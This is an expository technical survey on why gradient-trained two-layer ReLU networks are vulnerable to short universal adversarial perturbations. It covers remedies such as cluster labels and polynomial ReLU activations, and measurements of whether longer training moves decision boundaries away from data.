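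From there, moving further along $u$ lowers the output. The negative neurons must have enough total influence to give every negative training example an output of $-1$. There are at least $cm$ such examples, and each requires an influence of about $1/(d+1)$, so the total is at least about $cm/(d+1)$. A further move of $\eta_2 u$ is therefore enough to lower the output from 1 to $-1$, where $\eta_2$ is about $2/(cm)$ if $mp$ is small compared with $d$.

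The vector $u$ is a sum of $m$ nearly perpendicular vectors of length $\sqrt d$, so its length is about $\sqrt{md}$. Multiplying by $2/(cm)$ gives $z$ a length of order $\sqrt d/(c\sqrt m)$. The perturbation contains only a small multiple of each example, but the effects of these multiples on the output add up much faster than their lengths do.

### How short is the perturbation?

Vardi and colleagues prove the bound with a constant of $18\sqrt2 \approx 25.5$. They round generously in the proof, and without that rounding the same expressions give about 4.3 for large $d$. One case the theorem covers is a dataset of 3,332 exactly orthogonal inputs of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, half of them labeled positive, which is almost the largest such dataset it allows.

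One KKT point for these data has two neurons. The positive neuron has a bias of 0.125, a weight of 0.00875 on each position that belongs to a positive example and a weight of $-0.00125$ on each position that belongs to a negative one. The negative neuron is its mirror image. On any training example, one neuron gives 1 and the other is exactly at its kink. (These are the weights before the rescaling that gives each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights equal norm.)

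| Quantity | L2 distance |
|---|---|
| Between any two training examples | 141.4 |
| Largest input margin that any classifier could have | 70.7 |
| Input margin of the isolating network | 50 |
| Length of $z$ in the proof, for every KKT point | 8.7 |
| Input margin of the two-neuron KKT point | 1.7 |

Part of the gap between the last two rows arises because $z$ must take the output all the way to $-1$, which requires a perturbation of length 3.5 for the two-neuron network. The rest arises because the proof must also cover every other KKT point.

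For random inputs, the theorem is useful only in very high dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, the limit on $m$ allows about a dozen examples, and the proof gives a perturbation of length about 200, which is longer than the distance between two examples. The length given by the proof falls below half that distance only when the dimension $d$ exceeds about a million. Experiments would have to determine whether networks of ordinary size have the same weakness.

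### Experiments beyond the limit on dataset size

Vardi and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on random inputs with random labels, in dimensions $d$ from 100 to 1,000. They used $d^{0.5}$, $d^{0.8}$, $d$, $d^{1.2}$ or $d^{1.5}$ examples, up to about 31,600. Even the smallest datasets exceeded the theorem's exact limit, which is about five random inputs in 1,000 dimensions.

They used the exponential loss and stochastic gradient descent with batches of 5,000, which is ordinary gradient descent for smaller datasets. Because the gradients become tiny late in training, they raised the learning rate by 10 percent every 100 steps and stopped when the loss fell below $10^{-30}$. They counted an example as on the margin if its output margin was within 10 percent of the smallest. They then multiplied each of these examples by its label, added up the results, and measured how far they had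 to move the examples along this single direction to flip the predictions for all of them.

With 1,000 hidden neurons, the required distance was far below $\sqrt d$ for every dataset size. All examples were on the margin in the dataset of $d^{0.5}$ examples, and at least 92 percent were in the larger datasets. A single short perturbation therefore flipped almost the whole training set. In other runs with $m = d$, varying the width from 100 to 8,000 barely changed the distance.

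The comparison with $\sqrt d$ is less clear for the largest datasets. The robust construction needs one neuron per example, but the networks in those runs had only 1,000 neurons for up to 31,600 examples. The experiments do not show that a network of that width could have been much more robust.

Vardi and colleagues also extend the theorem to datasets of any size, provided that the examples on the margin satisfy its conditions. The perturbation then provably flips the network's classification of those examples. The extension does not cover the experiments, because nearly all the examples in them were on the margin. Vardi and colleagues conjecture that the limit on $m$ comes from their proof technique and that a much weaker limit would be enough.

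### Clustered data and unseen examples

The 2022 theorem covers only attacks on training examples, and its near-orthogonality assumption forces the dataset to be smaller than the input dimension. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions by requiring cluster centres, instead of individual inputs, to be nearly orthogonal.

Their data come from $k$ clusters whose centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ have length $\sqrt d$. Each cluster has one label. An example is a randomly chosen centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma \le 1$ in every coordinate. With $p$ now standing for the largest absolute inner product between two centres, they assume that

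$$k\,\big(p + 4\sigma\sqrt d \ln d + 1\big) \;\le\; \frac{d - 4\sigma\sqrt d \ln d + 1}{10}.$$

With orthogonal centres in 10,000 dimensions and noise of length about 1 ($\sigma = 0.01$), this allows 26 clusters. If the noise is as long as the centres ($\sigma = 1$), even two clusters require about 1.4 million dimensions.

Frei and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network at any KKT point classifies new examples almost perfectly. For $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, the training set needs at least $k \ln^2 d$ examples, so that it almost certainly includes some from every cluster. The proof also requires an upper limit on the size of the training set, but this limit grows faster than any power of $d$. For 26 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, 2,206 training examples are enough, and the proof's bound on the test error is below $10^{-14}$. The result holds even when the network has far more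 weights than there are training examples.

They then show that a robust and accurate network exists:

$$f(x) = \sum_{q=1}^{k} y_q\, \sigma\!\left( \frac{4\, \mu_q \cdot x}{d} - 2 \right),$$

where $y_q$ is the label of cluster $q$. At a cluster centre, that cluster's neuron gives 2, and all the others receive about $-2$ and stay off. For large $d$, flipping the prediction on a new example almost always takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/8$.

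KKT points do not have this robustness. Under the same conditions as the accuracy result, and with high probability over the training set, a vector $z = \eta \sum_q y_q \mu_q$ of length $O(\sqrt{d/(c^2 k)})$ flips the prediction on almost every new example. As before, the attacker subtracts it from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. Here $c$ is the fraction of clusters with the rarer label. If this fraction does not shrink as $k$ grows, the length is $O(\sqrt{d/k})$. The direction of $z$ depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, so the attack is again universal and transferable.

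The hidden constant matters when $k$ is small. Even if the constant were 1, the attack would be shorter than $\sqrt d/8$ only if there were more than 64 clusters.

### Responding to every cluster at once

Frei and colleagues explain their result by comparison with a linear classifier, $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with

$$w = \frac1d \sum_{q=1}^{k} y_q \mu_q.$$

If the centres are orthogonal, its output at each centre is that cluster's label, $+1$ or $-1$, so it is accurate. Its weight vector has length $\sqrt{k/d}$, so each centre is $\sqrt{d/k}$ from the boundary. In 10,000 dimensions with 100 clusters, that distance is 10. The robust network has an output of 2 at a centre and a slope of 0.04 near it, so its boundary is 50 away.

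Near an example, only one neuron in the robust network is active, so the output depends only on movement along the direction of that example's cluster. The linear classifier's output depends on movement along all $k$ cluster directions, so an attacker can make a small change along each of them and the effects add up. With 100 clusters, the attack of length 10 consists of 100 perpendicular changes of length 1.

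Frei and colleagues prove that a trained ReLU network has the same weakness, even though it is not linear. At a KKT point, the total influence of a cluster's training examples on the positive neurons is about the same for every positive cluster, and the same holds for negative clusters and negative neurons. A perturbation of length $s$ along $z$ therefore changes the output by at least a constant times $s\sqrt{c^2k/d}$, while the output is bounded by a constant.

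This even spread of influence also makes the network accurate. The positive neurons together have a substantial component along every positive cluster, so a new example from any of those clusters gets a positive output. The proofs of accuracy and non-robustness both use this property, although the robust network is accurate without it.

The result also means the trained network does not act like a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. If the noise has length about 1, that classifier is just as accurate, but flipping its prediction takes a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$.

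As the noise shrinks to zero, each cluster becomes a single point and the data become nearly orthogonal examples. Frei and colleagues therefore call their theorem a strict generalization of the 2022 one. This is true up to constants, since their condition has a factor of 10 where the earlier one has 3.

### How far the theorems reach

Both theorems cover every KKT point, including the global optimum of the max-margin problem, so even an algorithm that always found the largest possible parameter margin would return a network vulnerable to a short universal perturbation. The weakness is therefore not caused by gradient flow stopping at a poor KKT point, which an earlier section showed can happen.

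Making a network wider does not ensure robustness either. Frei and colleagues note that the bias of gradient flow can lead even a very wide network to a non-robust solution. Earlier work by Bubeck and Sellke suggested that a network needs many more weights than training examples to fit its data with a small Lipschitz constant, but having enough weights does not guarantee that training finds such a solution. The initial weights can affect which KKT point training reaches, but every KKT point is non-robust. The theorems assume that training reaches a low enough loss for convergence to a KKT point, and neither paper proves that it will.

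Training approaches a KKT point but never quite reaches it. The 2022 result still applies after a finite time, because the perturbation takes the limiting network's output past zero to $-1$ or $+1$. Since the direction of the weights converges, the same perturbation eventually flips every training example and continues to do so from then on. The proof gives no estimate of when that happens.

The theorems put one upper limit on the input margins of all KKT points but do not rank the points below that limit, so they do not imply that a larger parameter margin always means a smaller input margin. On other data, the two margins can rise together, as in the example by Vardi, Shamir and Srebro with two inputs in the plane. In the two-neuron network that Smorodinsky and colleagues study, the only KKT direction has the largest possible input margin. This does not contradict the theorems, because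 the network's two inputs, $1$ and $-1$, point in opposite directions, as far from orthogonal as possible.

The comparison is meaningful only if the data are also well separated. If examples with opposite labels were close together, no classifier could be robust, regardless of the training method. Both papers measure perturbations in the L2 norm, and neither proves a corresponding gap for L1 or L-infinity.

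Frei and colleagues make assumptions that also imply the classes are linearly separable. They conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters, including cases where the classes are not linearly separable. Vardi and colleagues list the case of deeper ReLU networks as an open question.

### Later results

Papers from 2025 and 2026 treat the weakness as established. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite Frei and colleagues' theorem together with a result from *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023). The second result, however, concerns a different cause.

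Melamed and colleagues study training data that lie in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the input space. Gradient descent changes the first-layer weights only within that subspace, so the weights keep their random initial components in the other directions. An attacker can exploit these components with a small perturbation perpendicular to all the data. The result covers any input in the subspace and does not require nearly orthogonal examples or infinitely long training. However, it requires many more dimensions outside the subspace than neurons. For example, a network with 100 neurons needs more than 60,000 such dimensions.

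The max-margin bias does not produce this second weakness. At a KKT point, every weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so a perturbation perpendicular to all of them does not change the output. Melamed and colleagues show that smaller initial weights or an L2 penalty on the weights can reduce the weakness, whereas the theorems about KKT points hold for any initialization.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, study Frei and colleagues' cluster setting. *Feature Averaging* (2024) uses the same setting to examine what the hidden neurons learn. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, derive the best possible robustness when the cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1. No classifier can reliably withstand L2 perturbations of length $\sqrt2/2 \approx 0.71$, which is half the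 distance between two centres. In high dimensions, the classifier with the lowest possible error rate comes arbitrarily close to this limit, essentially by choosing the nearest centre. Robustness on these data therefore does not require giving up accuracy.

Their experiment used 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions. With these 20 clusters, the linear classifier that weights all the centres equally has an input margin of only $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$ at each centre. After ordinary training, a two-layer ReLU network with 200 neurons and no biases fell well short of the best possible robustness. So did a four-layer network, a network with tanh units and a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss, which suggests that the weakness is not specific to two-layer ReLU networks. However, a network with a polynomial version of the ReLU came close to the optimum on the same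 data, so the weakness is not universal.

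## Which changes to the network or the labels make the trained network robust?

On clustered data, ordinary training can produce a robust network if we label each example with its cluster instead of only its class, or if we replace the ReLU with an activation that grows faster. Both changes affect what individual neurons learn. With two class labels and ReLUs, every neuron ends up pointing along the average of its class's cluster centres, a result researchers call feature averaging.

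### What ReLU neurons learn

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan, Lyu and Li analyse gradient descent step by step on clustered data like Frei and colleagues', but with exactly perpendicular centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$. The centres again have length $\sqrt d$, the noise has standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, and the two classes have similar numbers of clusters. The network has $m$ positive and $m$ negative ReLU neurons, with output weights fixed at $1/m$ and $-1/m$. Gradient descent trains the hidden weights and biases on the logistic loss, starting from very small random values.

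After enough steps, every positive neuron's weight vector is close to

$$\lambda \sum_{j \in J_+} \frac{\mu_j}{d},$$

where $J_+$ is the set of positive clusters and $\lambda$ is a positive number that is the same for all neurons. The negative neurons have the same form with the negative clusters, and the biases stay close to zero. As in Frei and colleagues' theorem, the network is accurate on new examples, but a perturbation of length $O(\sqrt{d/k})$ flips almost every prediction.

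The averaging comes from the form of the gradient. Each step adds multiples of training examples to a neuron's weights, so a weight vector is a combination of cluster centres and noise, plus its tiny starting value. For a positive neuron, one step raises the coefficient of $\mu_j/d$ for a positive cluster $j$ by

$$\frac{\eta\, d}{n m} \sum_i \frac{1}{1 + e^{q_i}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $n$ is the number of training examples and $q_i$ is the output margin of example $i$. The sum runs over the examples in cluster $j$ that activate the neuron.

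This increase is nearly the same for every positive cluster. After the first step, each example activates all the neurons of its class. The output margins also stay close together, because an example with a smaller margin has a larger term in the sum, so its margin grows faster. No neuron specializes in one cluster, because each positive cluster adds about the same amount to each positive neuron.

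Min and Vidal conjectured in 2024 that a ReLU network trained from small initial weights approaches this averaging classifier. *Feature Averaging* settles the conjecture for a slightly different setting, where the output weights are fixed rather than trained.

Unlike the theorems about KKT points, *Feature Averaging* describes the actual weights after a finite number of steps and proves that training succeeds in classifying the data correctly. But it assumes tiny initial weights, exactly perpendicular cluster centres, a dimension at least of order $k^{10}$ and a number of examples at least of order $k^7$, where $k$ is the number of clusters. If the hidden constants were 1, ten clusters would require ten billion dimensions and ten million examples.

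### Training on cluster labels

The remedy in *Feature Averaging* is to train the network to predict which of the $k$ clusters an example belongs to. The network has one score per cluster,

$$g_j(x) = \frac1h \sum_{r=1}^{h} \sigma(w_{j,r} \cdot x),$$

with a fixed number $h$ of neurons per score and no biases. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{g_j(x)}$, and training minimizes the cross-entropy loss. To recover the original two classes, one adds up the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracts those of the negative ones.

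Training on an example from cluster $j$ now raises score $j$ and lowers all the others, including those of clusters in the same class. The paper proves that every neuron in group $j$ converges to the direction of $\mu_j$ alone. The resulting two-class classifier is almost always robust to any perturbation shorter than $\sqrt d/10$. This radius is optimal up to a constant factor, but it exceeds $\sqrt{d/k}$ only when there are more than 100 clusters.

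The new labels also change which network has the largest parameter margin. On noise-free centres with two class labels and half of the clusters in each class, the averaging network has $\sqrt{k/2}$ times the parameter margin of a bias-free network with specialized neurons. With cluster labels on the same centres, score $j$ must exceed every other score at $\mu_j$ by the required output margin. ReLU scores are never negative, so score $j$ must be at least that large. The shortest weight vectors that meet this requirement point in the direction of $\mu_j$. With these weights, every other score is zero at $\mu_j$, so the specialized network has the largest possible parameter margin.

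Cluster labels alone do not guarantee specialization. *Feature Averaging* gives a counterexample in which the weight vector for score $j$ is $\mu_j$ plus the sum of all the centres in its class. This network also identifies almost every cluster correctly and has a tiny loss, but perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ fool the resulting two-class classifier. For ten clusters, its parameter margin is $\sqrt 8 \approx 2.8$ times smaller than the specialized network's. In this example, a preference for large parameter margins would favour the robust solution.

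The softmax is also essential. When the scores are large, the cluster with the highest score dominates the sum of exponentials, so the classifier effectively chooses the nearest centre. If the classifier instead adds the positive scores and subtracts the negative ones, an attacker can raise many negative scores slightly, and these changes add up. The L2 input margins for ten noise-free clusters in 3,072 dimensions are as follows.

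| Two-class classifier | L2 input margin |
|---|---|
| Averaging neurons | 17.5 |
| Specialized neurons, sum of scores | 22.6 |
| Specialized neurons, softmax with very large weights | 39.2 |

The last value is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier can exceed it. Specialized neurons alone account for only a small part of the improvement.

### Experiments with finer labels

The synthetic experiment in *Feature Averaging* used these numbers of clusters and dimensions, with 1,000 examples, ten neurons and 100 training steps. With two labels, each neuron had about the same cosine with all five centres of its class (an exact average would give $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$). With ten labels, each neuron lined up with one centre.

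The averaging still occurred when there were 50,000 examples, when the centres had cosines of up to 0.009 with each other, and when their lengths varied from 0.6 to 1.4 times the standard length. But it depended on a small step size and small initial weights.

To test real images, the experimenters divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They replaced the final layer of a ResNet18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 with a two-layer ReLU network of 30 hidden neurons, and trained only these two layers. They treated the average feature vector of each original class as a cluster centre. Training on the two group labels again appeared to give averaged features, and training on the ten class labels gave specialized ones.

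The evidence for averaging is weaker here than on synthetic data. The network trained on two labels has 15 positive neurons with no natural grouping. The experimenters divided them into five groups of three and averaged the weights within each group, which would make even specialized neurons look partly averaged. A similar experiment used image features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and averaged groups of 100 neurons. Averaging that many neurons could produce the whole pattern by itself.

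The robustness tests do not have this problem. They used ResNet18 networks trained from scratch on the two CIFAR-10 groups and on odd versus even MNIST digits, with either two or ten labels. The attacks used projected gradient descent, which searches for a harmful perturbation in repeated small steps. As the allowed perturbation grew, the networks trained on ten labels kept higher accuracy than those trained on two, under both L2 and L-infinity attacks. These comparisons used sums of scores instead of softmax probabilities, so they did not test the exact classifier in the theorem.

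### A polynomial ReLU

Min and Vidal keep the two class labels and change the activation. Their network is

$$f_p(\theta; x) = \sum_j v_j\, \frac{\sigma(w_j \cdot x)^p}{\|w_j\|^{p-1}}, \qquad p \ge 1,$$

which they call a polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, network. It has no biases, and $p = 1$ gives the ordinary ReLU network. Dividing by $\|w_j\|^{p-1}$ keeps the network homogeneous of order 2 in its weights for every $p$.

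For an input $x$ of length 1, each neuron's output is $\sigma(w_j \cdot x)$ multiplied by the $(p-1)$-th power of the cosine of the angle between $w_j$ and $x$. A neuron that points directly at a centre therefore has the same output there as a ReLU. With $p = 3$, a neuron at 60 degrees to the input has a cosine of 0.5, so its output is a quarter of a ReLU's. A neuron that points along the average of six perpendicular centres has a cosine of $1/\sqrt6$ with each of them, so its output at each centre is only a sixth of a ReLU's.

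This changes the direction in which neurons turn early in training. When the initial weights are small, the neurons first change direction while staying short, and then grow with their directions nearly fixed. Min and Vidal derive an approximate formula for the first phase when the training examples are the perpendicular centres themselves. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be a positive neuron's cosines with two positive centres that activate it. Their formula implies

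$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{c_1}{c_2} = p\,\big(c_1^{\,p-2} - c_2^{\,p-2}\big).$$

Suppose $c_1 = 0.6$ and $c_2 = 0.3$. For $p = 1$ the right-hand side is about $-1.7$, so the cosines become more equal and the neuron turns towards the average. For $p = 3$ it is $+0.9$, so the neuron turns towards the centre it was already closer to. For $p = 2$ the ratio does not change.

### From a conjecture to a theorem

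In their 2024 paper, Min and Vidal prove robustness only for classifiers that they construct by hand. Because their cluster centres have length 1, the radii are smaller than those in *Feature Averaging* by a factor of $\sqrt d$. The averaging ReLU classifier can withstand L2 perturbations of up to about $1/\sqrt k$. The specialized classifier

$$F^{(p)}(x) = \sum_{j \in J_+} \sigma(\mu_j \cdot x)^p - \sum_{j \in J_-} \sigma(\mu_j \cdot x)^p$$

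comes close to the best possible radius, $\sqrt2/2$, if $p \ge 2$. Both statements hold with high probability for a new example when the noise is small or the dimension is high.

They also proved a partial result about early training. With $p = 1$, a neuron that is close to its class's average direction stays close. With $p \ge 3$, neurons cannot approach the average from a distance and tend to stay near individual centres. It was still a conjecture that training as a whole leads to the averaging classifier for $p = 1$ and to $F^{(p)}$ for $p \ge 3$. They also expected an upper limit on $p$, because a very large power makes almost all outputs and gradients vanish, which stalls training.

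Experiments testing the conjecture used networks of 2,000 neurons, trained on six positive and four negative clusters in 1,000 dimensions. The initial weights had a standard deviation of $10^{-7}$. With $p = 1$, the neurons with the largest contributions lined up with the two class averages. With $p = 3$, they lined up with the individual cluster centres, and the network was much more robust to L2 attacks. For ten clusters, the theoretical robustness radius is 0.32 with $p = 1$ and 0.71 with $p = 3$.

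In 2025, Min and Vidal proved that gradient flow approaches $F^{(p)}$ for every $p > 2$, under somewhat different conditions. The trained network withstands L2 perturbations of up to $\sqrt2/2$ minus a term of order $\alpha^{2/p}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\alpha$ is the typical length of the noise. Training therefore finds a nearly optimal classifier without using adversarial examples. The proof first shows that each relevant neuron turns towards the nearest centre of its class, and then that the combined squared length of the neurons at each centre approaches 1.

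The proof requires that every centre be the closest one to at least one neuron of its class, and that no neuron start near the dividing line between two centres. Random initial weights violate the second condition in high dimensions, because a random direction has a cosine close to zero with every centre. Min and Vidal found in experiments that training from random weights still reaches the robust classifier. The proof also requires initial weights with a scale of order $\alpha^{8k}$. For ten clusters and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is $10^{-80}$, ignoring the factors the notation omits, which is far below the $10^{-7}$ in their earlier experiment.

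The theorem uses the square loss, which does not drive the weights to infinity, so Lyu and Li's theorem does not apply. The robustness comes from the directions that neurons take early in training, not from a rising parameter margin. Min and Vidal state that most of their analysis also works for the exponential and logistic losses, but that the late phase of training is harder to analyse. Their theorem does not address whether maximizing the parameter margin would favour the same network.

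### How the power changes the max-margin network

We can answer that question for perpendicular data using the dataset of 10,000 inputs $x_i = \sqrt d\, e_i$ from the earlier ReLU comparison. Each input is 100 in one position and zero elsewhere, and half the labels are positive. An averaging network can fit this data with two neurons, one per class, and a specialized network can fit it with one neuron per example. Both output exactly $+1$ or $-1$ on the training data.

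As with bias-free ReLU networks, the least squared weight norm is $2\sum_j |v_j|\,\|w_j\|$, and the parameter margin is 1 divided by this number.

In the averaging network, give each weight vector length 1. Its inner product with an example of its class is $\sqrt2$, so the outgoing weight must have absolute value $2^{-p/2}$. In the specialized network, the inner product is $\sqrt d$ and the outgoing weight has absolute value $d^{-p/2}$. Adding up the neurons gives

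$$\sum_j |v_j|\,\|w_j\| = 2 \cdot 2^{-p/2} \;\;\text{(averaging)}, \qquad \sum_j |v_j|\,\|w_j\| = d^{\,1-p/2} \;\;\text{(specialized)}.$$

Both sums equal 1 at $p = 2$. More generally, if each neuron serves $s$ examples of one class, the sum is $(s/d)^{p/2-1}$. Increasing $s$ therefore reduces the weight norm when $p < 2$ and increases it when $p > 2$. The early training dynamics also change at $p = 2$.

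The input margin of the averaging network is 1 for every $p$, because raising both neurons' outputs to the same power does not move the boundary. In the specialized network, an attacker lowers the example's own position to some value $a$ and raises $m$ positions of the opposite class to $b$. To reach the boundary, $m b^p$ must equal $a^p$, so the raised positions contribute

$$m b^2 = a^2\, m^{1-2/p}$$

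to the squared length of the attack. For $p < 2$ this shrinks as $m$ grows, so spreading the attack over many positions helps. For $p > 2$ the best choice is a single position. The shortest attack then lowers the example's own position from 100 to 50 and raises one opposite position to 50, for a length of $\sqrt{d/2} \approx 70.7$.

| Power $p$ | Parameter margin, averaging | Parameter margin, specialized | L2 input margin, averaging | L2 input margin, specialized |
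|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.005 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 1 | 23.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 70.7 |
| 3 | 0.707 | 50 | 1 | 70.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 70.7 |

At $p = 3$, the specialized network has both the larger parameter margin and the largest input margin that any classifier could have on these data. The data, the labels and the averaging network's decision boundary are the same as in the ReLU case. Only the weight norm needed to represent each classifier has changed. On these data, whether the network with the larger parameter margin also has the larger input margin depends on the parametrization.

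At $p = 3$, specialized networks attain the largest parameter margin of any pReLU network. A neuron with $|v_j|\,\|w_j\| = 1$ whose weight vector points along the unit vector $u$ adds at most $d^{p/2} \sum_i |u_i|^p$ in total to the examples' output margins. For $p > 2$, $\sum_i |u_i|^p$ is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when $u$ has a single nonzero entry. Since the output margins must add up to at least $d$, the sum of $|v_j|\,\|w_j\|$ over all neurons is at least $d^{1-p/2}$, and only specialized networks attain this value.

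The parameter margins can be compared only within a row, because each neuron's output grows with the $p$-th power of the input's length. For the same reason, the ReLU guarantee that the L2 input margin is at least twice the parameter margin fails for larger $p$. At $p = 3$, it would imply that the specialized network has an L2 input margin of at least 100.

The agreement is also specific to the L2 norm. At $p = 3$, the specialized network's L-infinity input margin is only 5.5, because an L-infinity attacker can raise all 5,000 opposite positions without increasing the perturbation's norm. The isolating ReLU network, which uses biases, has a margin of 50 on the same data.

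Convergence to a KKT point would still not guarantee robustness. By symmetry, the averaging network satisfies the KKT conditions at $p = 3$, even though its parameter margin is about 70 times smaller than the maximum. Neurons that start exactly at the average do not turn towards any one example. In the equation for early training, any small difference between a neuron's cosines grows, so the neurons' initial directions matter a great deal in Min and Vidal's proof.

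### Clusters that are not perpendicular

The change at $p = 2$ depends on the angle between clusters. Suppose that two inputs of the same class have equal length and cosine $\rho$, and that one neuron points halfway between them. Replace it with two neurons of half its strength, turned slightly towards the two inputs. Comparing the outputs to second order in the turning angle shows that this increases the parameter margin if

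$$p > \frac{2}{1 - \rho}.$$

The threshold for $p$ is 2 for perpendicular inputs and 4 for inputs 60 degrees apart, so $p = 3$ is no longer enough at 60 degrees. In that case, one shared neuron needs a squared weight norm about 13 percent smaller than that of two neurons aligned with the inputs.

Small correlations can also separate the two margins when there are many clusters. Suppose all 10,000 inputs share a component of 31.6 in one extra dimension, and each input's own entry is reduced to 94.9. The inputs still have length 100, but any two now have a cosine of 0.1. With $p = 3$, we can compare a network whose neurons point along the full inputs with one whose neurons leave out the common component.

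| Direction of each neuron | Parameter margin | L2 input margin |
|---|---|---|
| Along its full input | 49.95 | at most 21.8 |
| Along its input without the common component | 42.7 | 67.1 |

The first network, which has the larger parameter margin, is now less robust than the second. In the first network, every input slightly activates all the neurons. An attacker can add 10 to the common component, subtract 10 from the example's own entry and shift each of the other 9,999 entries by 0.17 against its label. Together, these changes have length 21.8 and bring the output to zero. In the second network, the other neurons are off, and the input margin is again the largest possible.

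This effect requires many clusters. At $p = 3$, the other neurons' contribution to the squared slope at an input is roughly $k\rho^4$ times that of the input's own neuron. With cosine 0.1, this factor is about 1 for 10,000 clusters and 0.002 for 20 clusters. Subtracting the average input from the data removes the common component and makes the inputs almost perpendicular again.

In their experiments on real data, Min and Vidal subtract the mean and rescale every input to length 1. In one experiment, they grouped the 256 object classes of the Caltech256 dataset into ten arbitrary larger classes and trained pReLU networks with 2,000 neurons on image features from a ResNet152 trained on ImageNet. The features formed visible clusters, and networks with larger powers were more accurate and more robust. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*,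 Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) study how to use such approximate clusters to prove robustness guarantees. They attribute the overly conservative bounds of existing methods to a failure to exploit structure.

Clustering does not fully explain the results on raw images. Min and Vidal trained 500-neuron networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, using the Adam optimizer and initial weights of ordinary size. Robustness to L-infinity attacks increased with $p$, and accuracy on unmodified images was slightly higher for $p > 1$ than for the ordinary ReLU. The hidden neurons did not specialize in individual digits, but their outputs varied along more independent directions than in the ReLU network. Min and Vidal conjecture that this causes the extra robustness. The gain also appeared when they trained the networks to recognize all ten digits, a task without hidden subclasses.

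## Does training longer move the decision boundary away from the data?

Training a network long after it fits its data can move the decision boundary away from the data, but this distance usually grows much less than the parameter margin does. The theorems about KKT points describe the limit of infinitely long training, and the boundary may still be far from its limiting position when real training stops. Even the limiting boundary may be close to the data.

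### A 21-fold rise in parameter margin

In 2019, Lyu and Li tested the effect of longer training on MNIST. Their network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, with biases only in the first layer to keep it homogeneous. They trained it by stochastic gradient descent on batches of 100 images and set the learning rate to a multiplier divided by the current training loss. If an epoch (one pass through the training set) lowered the loss, they raised the multiplier by about 15 percent. Otherwise they lowered it by about 7 percent and made another pass.

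Robustness was measured at five points in training. The parameter margin here is the smallest output margin divided by the product of the four layers' norms. If the layers have equal norms, this is 16 times the value obtained by dividing by $\|\theta\|^4$ instead.

| Epochs | Training loss | Parameter margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
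| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.000130 | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | 0.000461 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

To estimate input margins, they used the Carlini-Wagner attack, an optimization method that searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the predicted class. They then plotted robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and whose predicted class the attack cannot change within a given distance. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1.

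On training images, each network was more robust than the one before it at distances below about 0.3. At larger distances the first four networks kept this order, but the last was only marginally more robust than the second, third and fourth, and over some ranges no more robust. On test images the five networks were almost indistinguishable below a distance of 0.2, and above it the pattern was similar. The last network was clearly more robust than the first at these larger distances. The first eightfold rise in parameter margin therefore came with a gain in robustness, but the final 2.6-fold rise came with little or no gain at larger distances.

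Lyu and Li suggest that the network's local Lipschitz constant was also changing. If an image's margin grows 2.6-fold while its distance to the boundary stays the same, the normalized network must have become about 2.6 times steeper, on average, between the image and the boundary. They did not measure this steepness, but they propose combining longer training with methods that limit it.

The theory did not require the measured distances to grow. Even for the last network, the guaranteed distance is at most about 0.0008, which is hundreds of times smaller than 0.3. The parameter margin also depends only on the training image with the smallest output margin, while robust accuracy is measured over every image.

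### Later measurements disagree

Distances measured with an attack are upper bounds on the input margin, because the attack may miss a shorter perturbation. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is.

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that longer training improved robustness. For each combination of network and dataset, the researchers ran DeepFool on 100 test images and divided each perturbation's length by the image's length. This ratio rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch. The mean is much larger than the median because a few combinations account for most of the average gain.

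*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) reports the opposite trend with the same attack. They trained convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For both training and test images, the average distance to the boundary peaked after the first epoch and then fell, in L2 and in L-infinity. It fell even while the test error was still improving, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation.

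Part of the disagreement comes from when the measurements start. After one epoch a network still misclassifies some training images, so its parameter margin is negative and Lyu and Li's theorem does not yet apply. This difference in timing does not fully resolve the conflict, because Mickisch and colleagues report that the decline continued late in training, when the error was low. However, the theorem requires zero training error.

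In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained networks far beyond the point where test accuracy levelled off. They saw accuracy under L-infinity attacks rise suddenly, an effect they call delayed robustness. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the rise began after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps accuracy under attack almost equalled ordinary accuracy. They attribute this to the kinks in the network's piecewise linear function moving away from the training data and gathering near the decision boundary.

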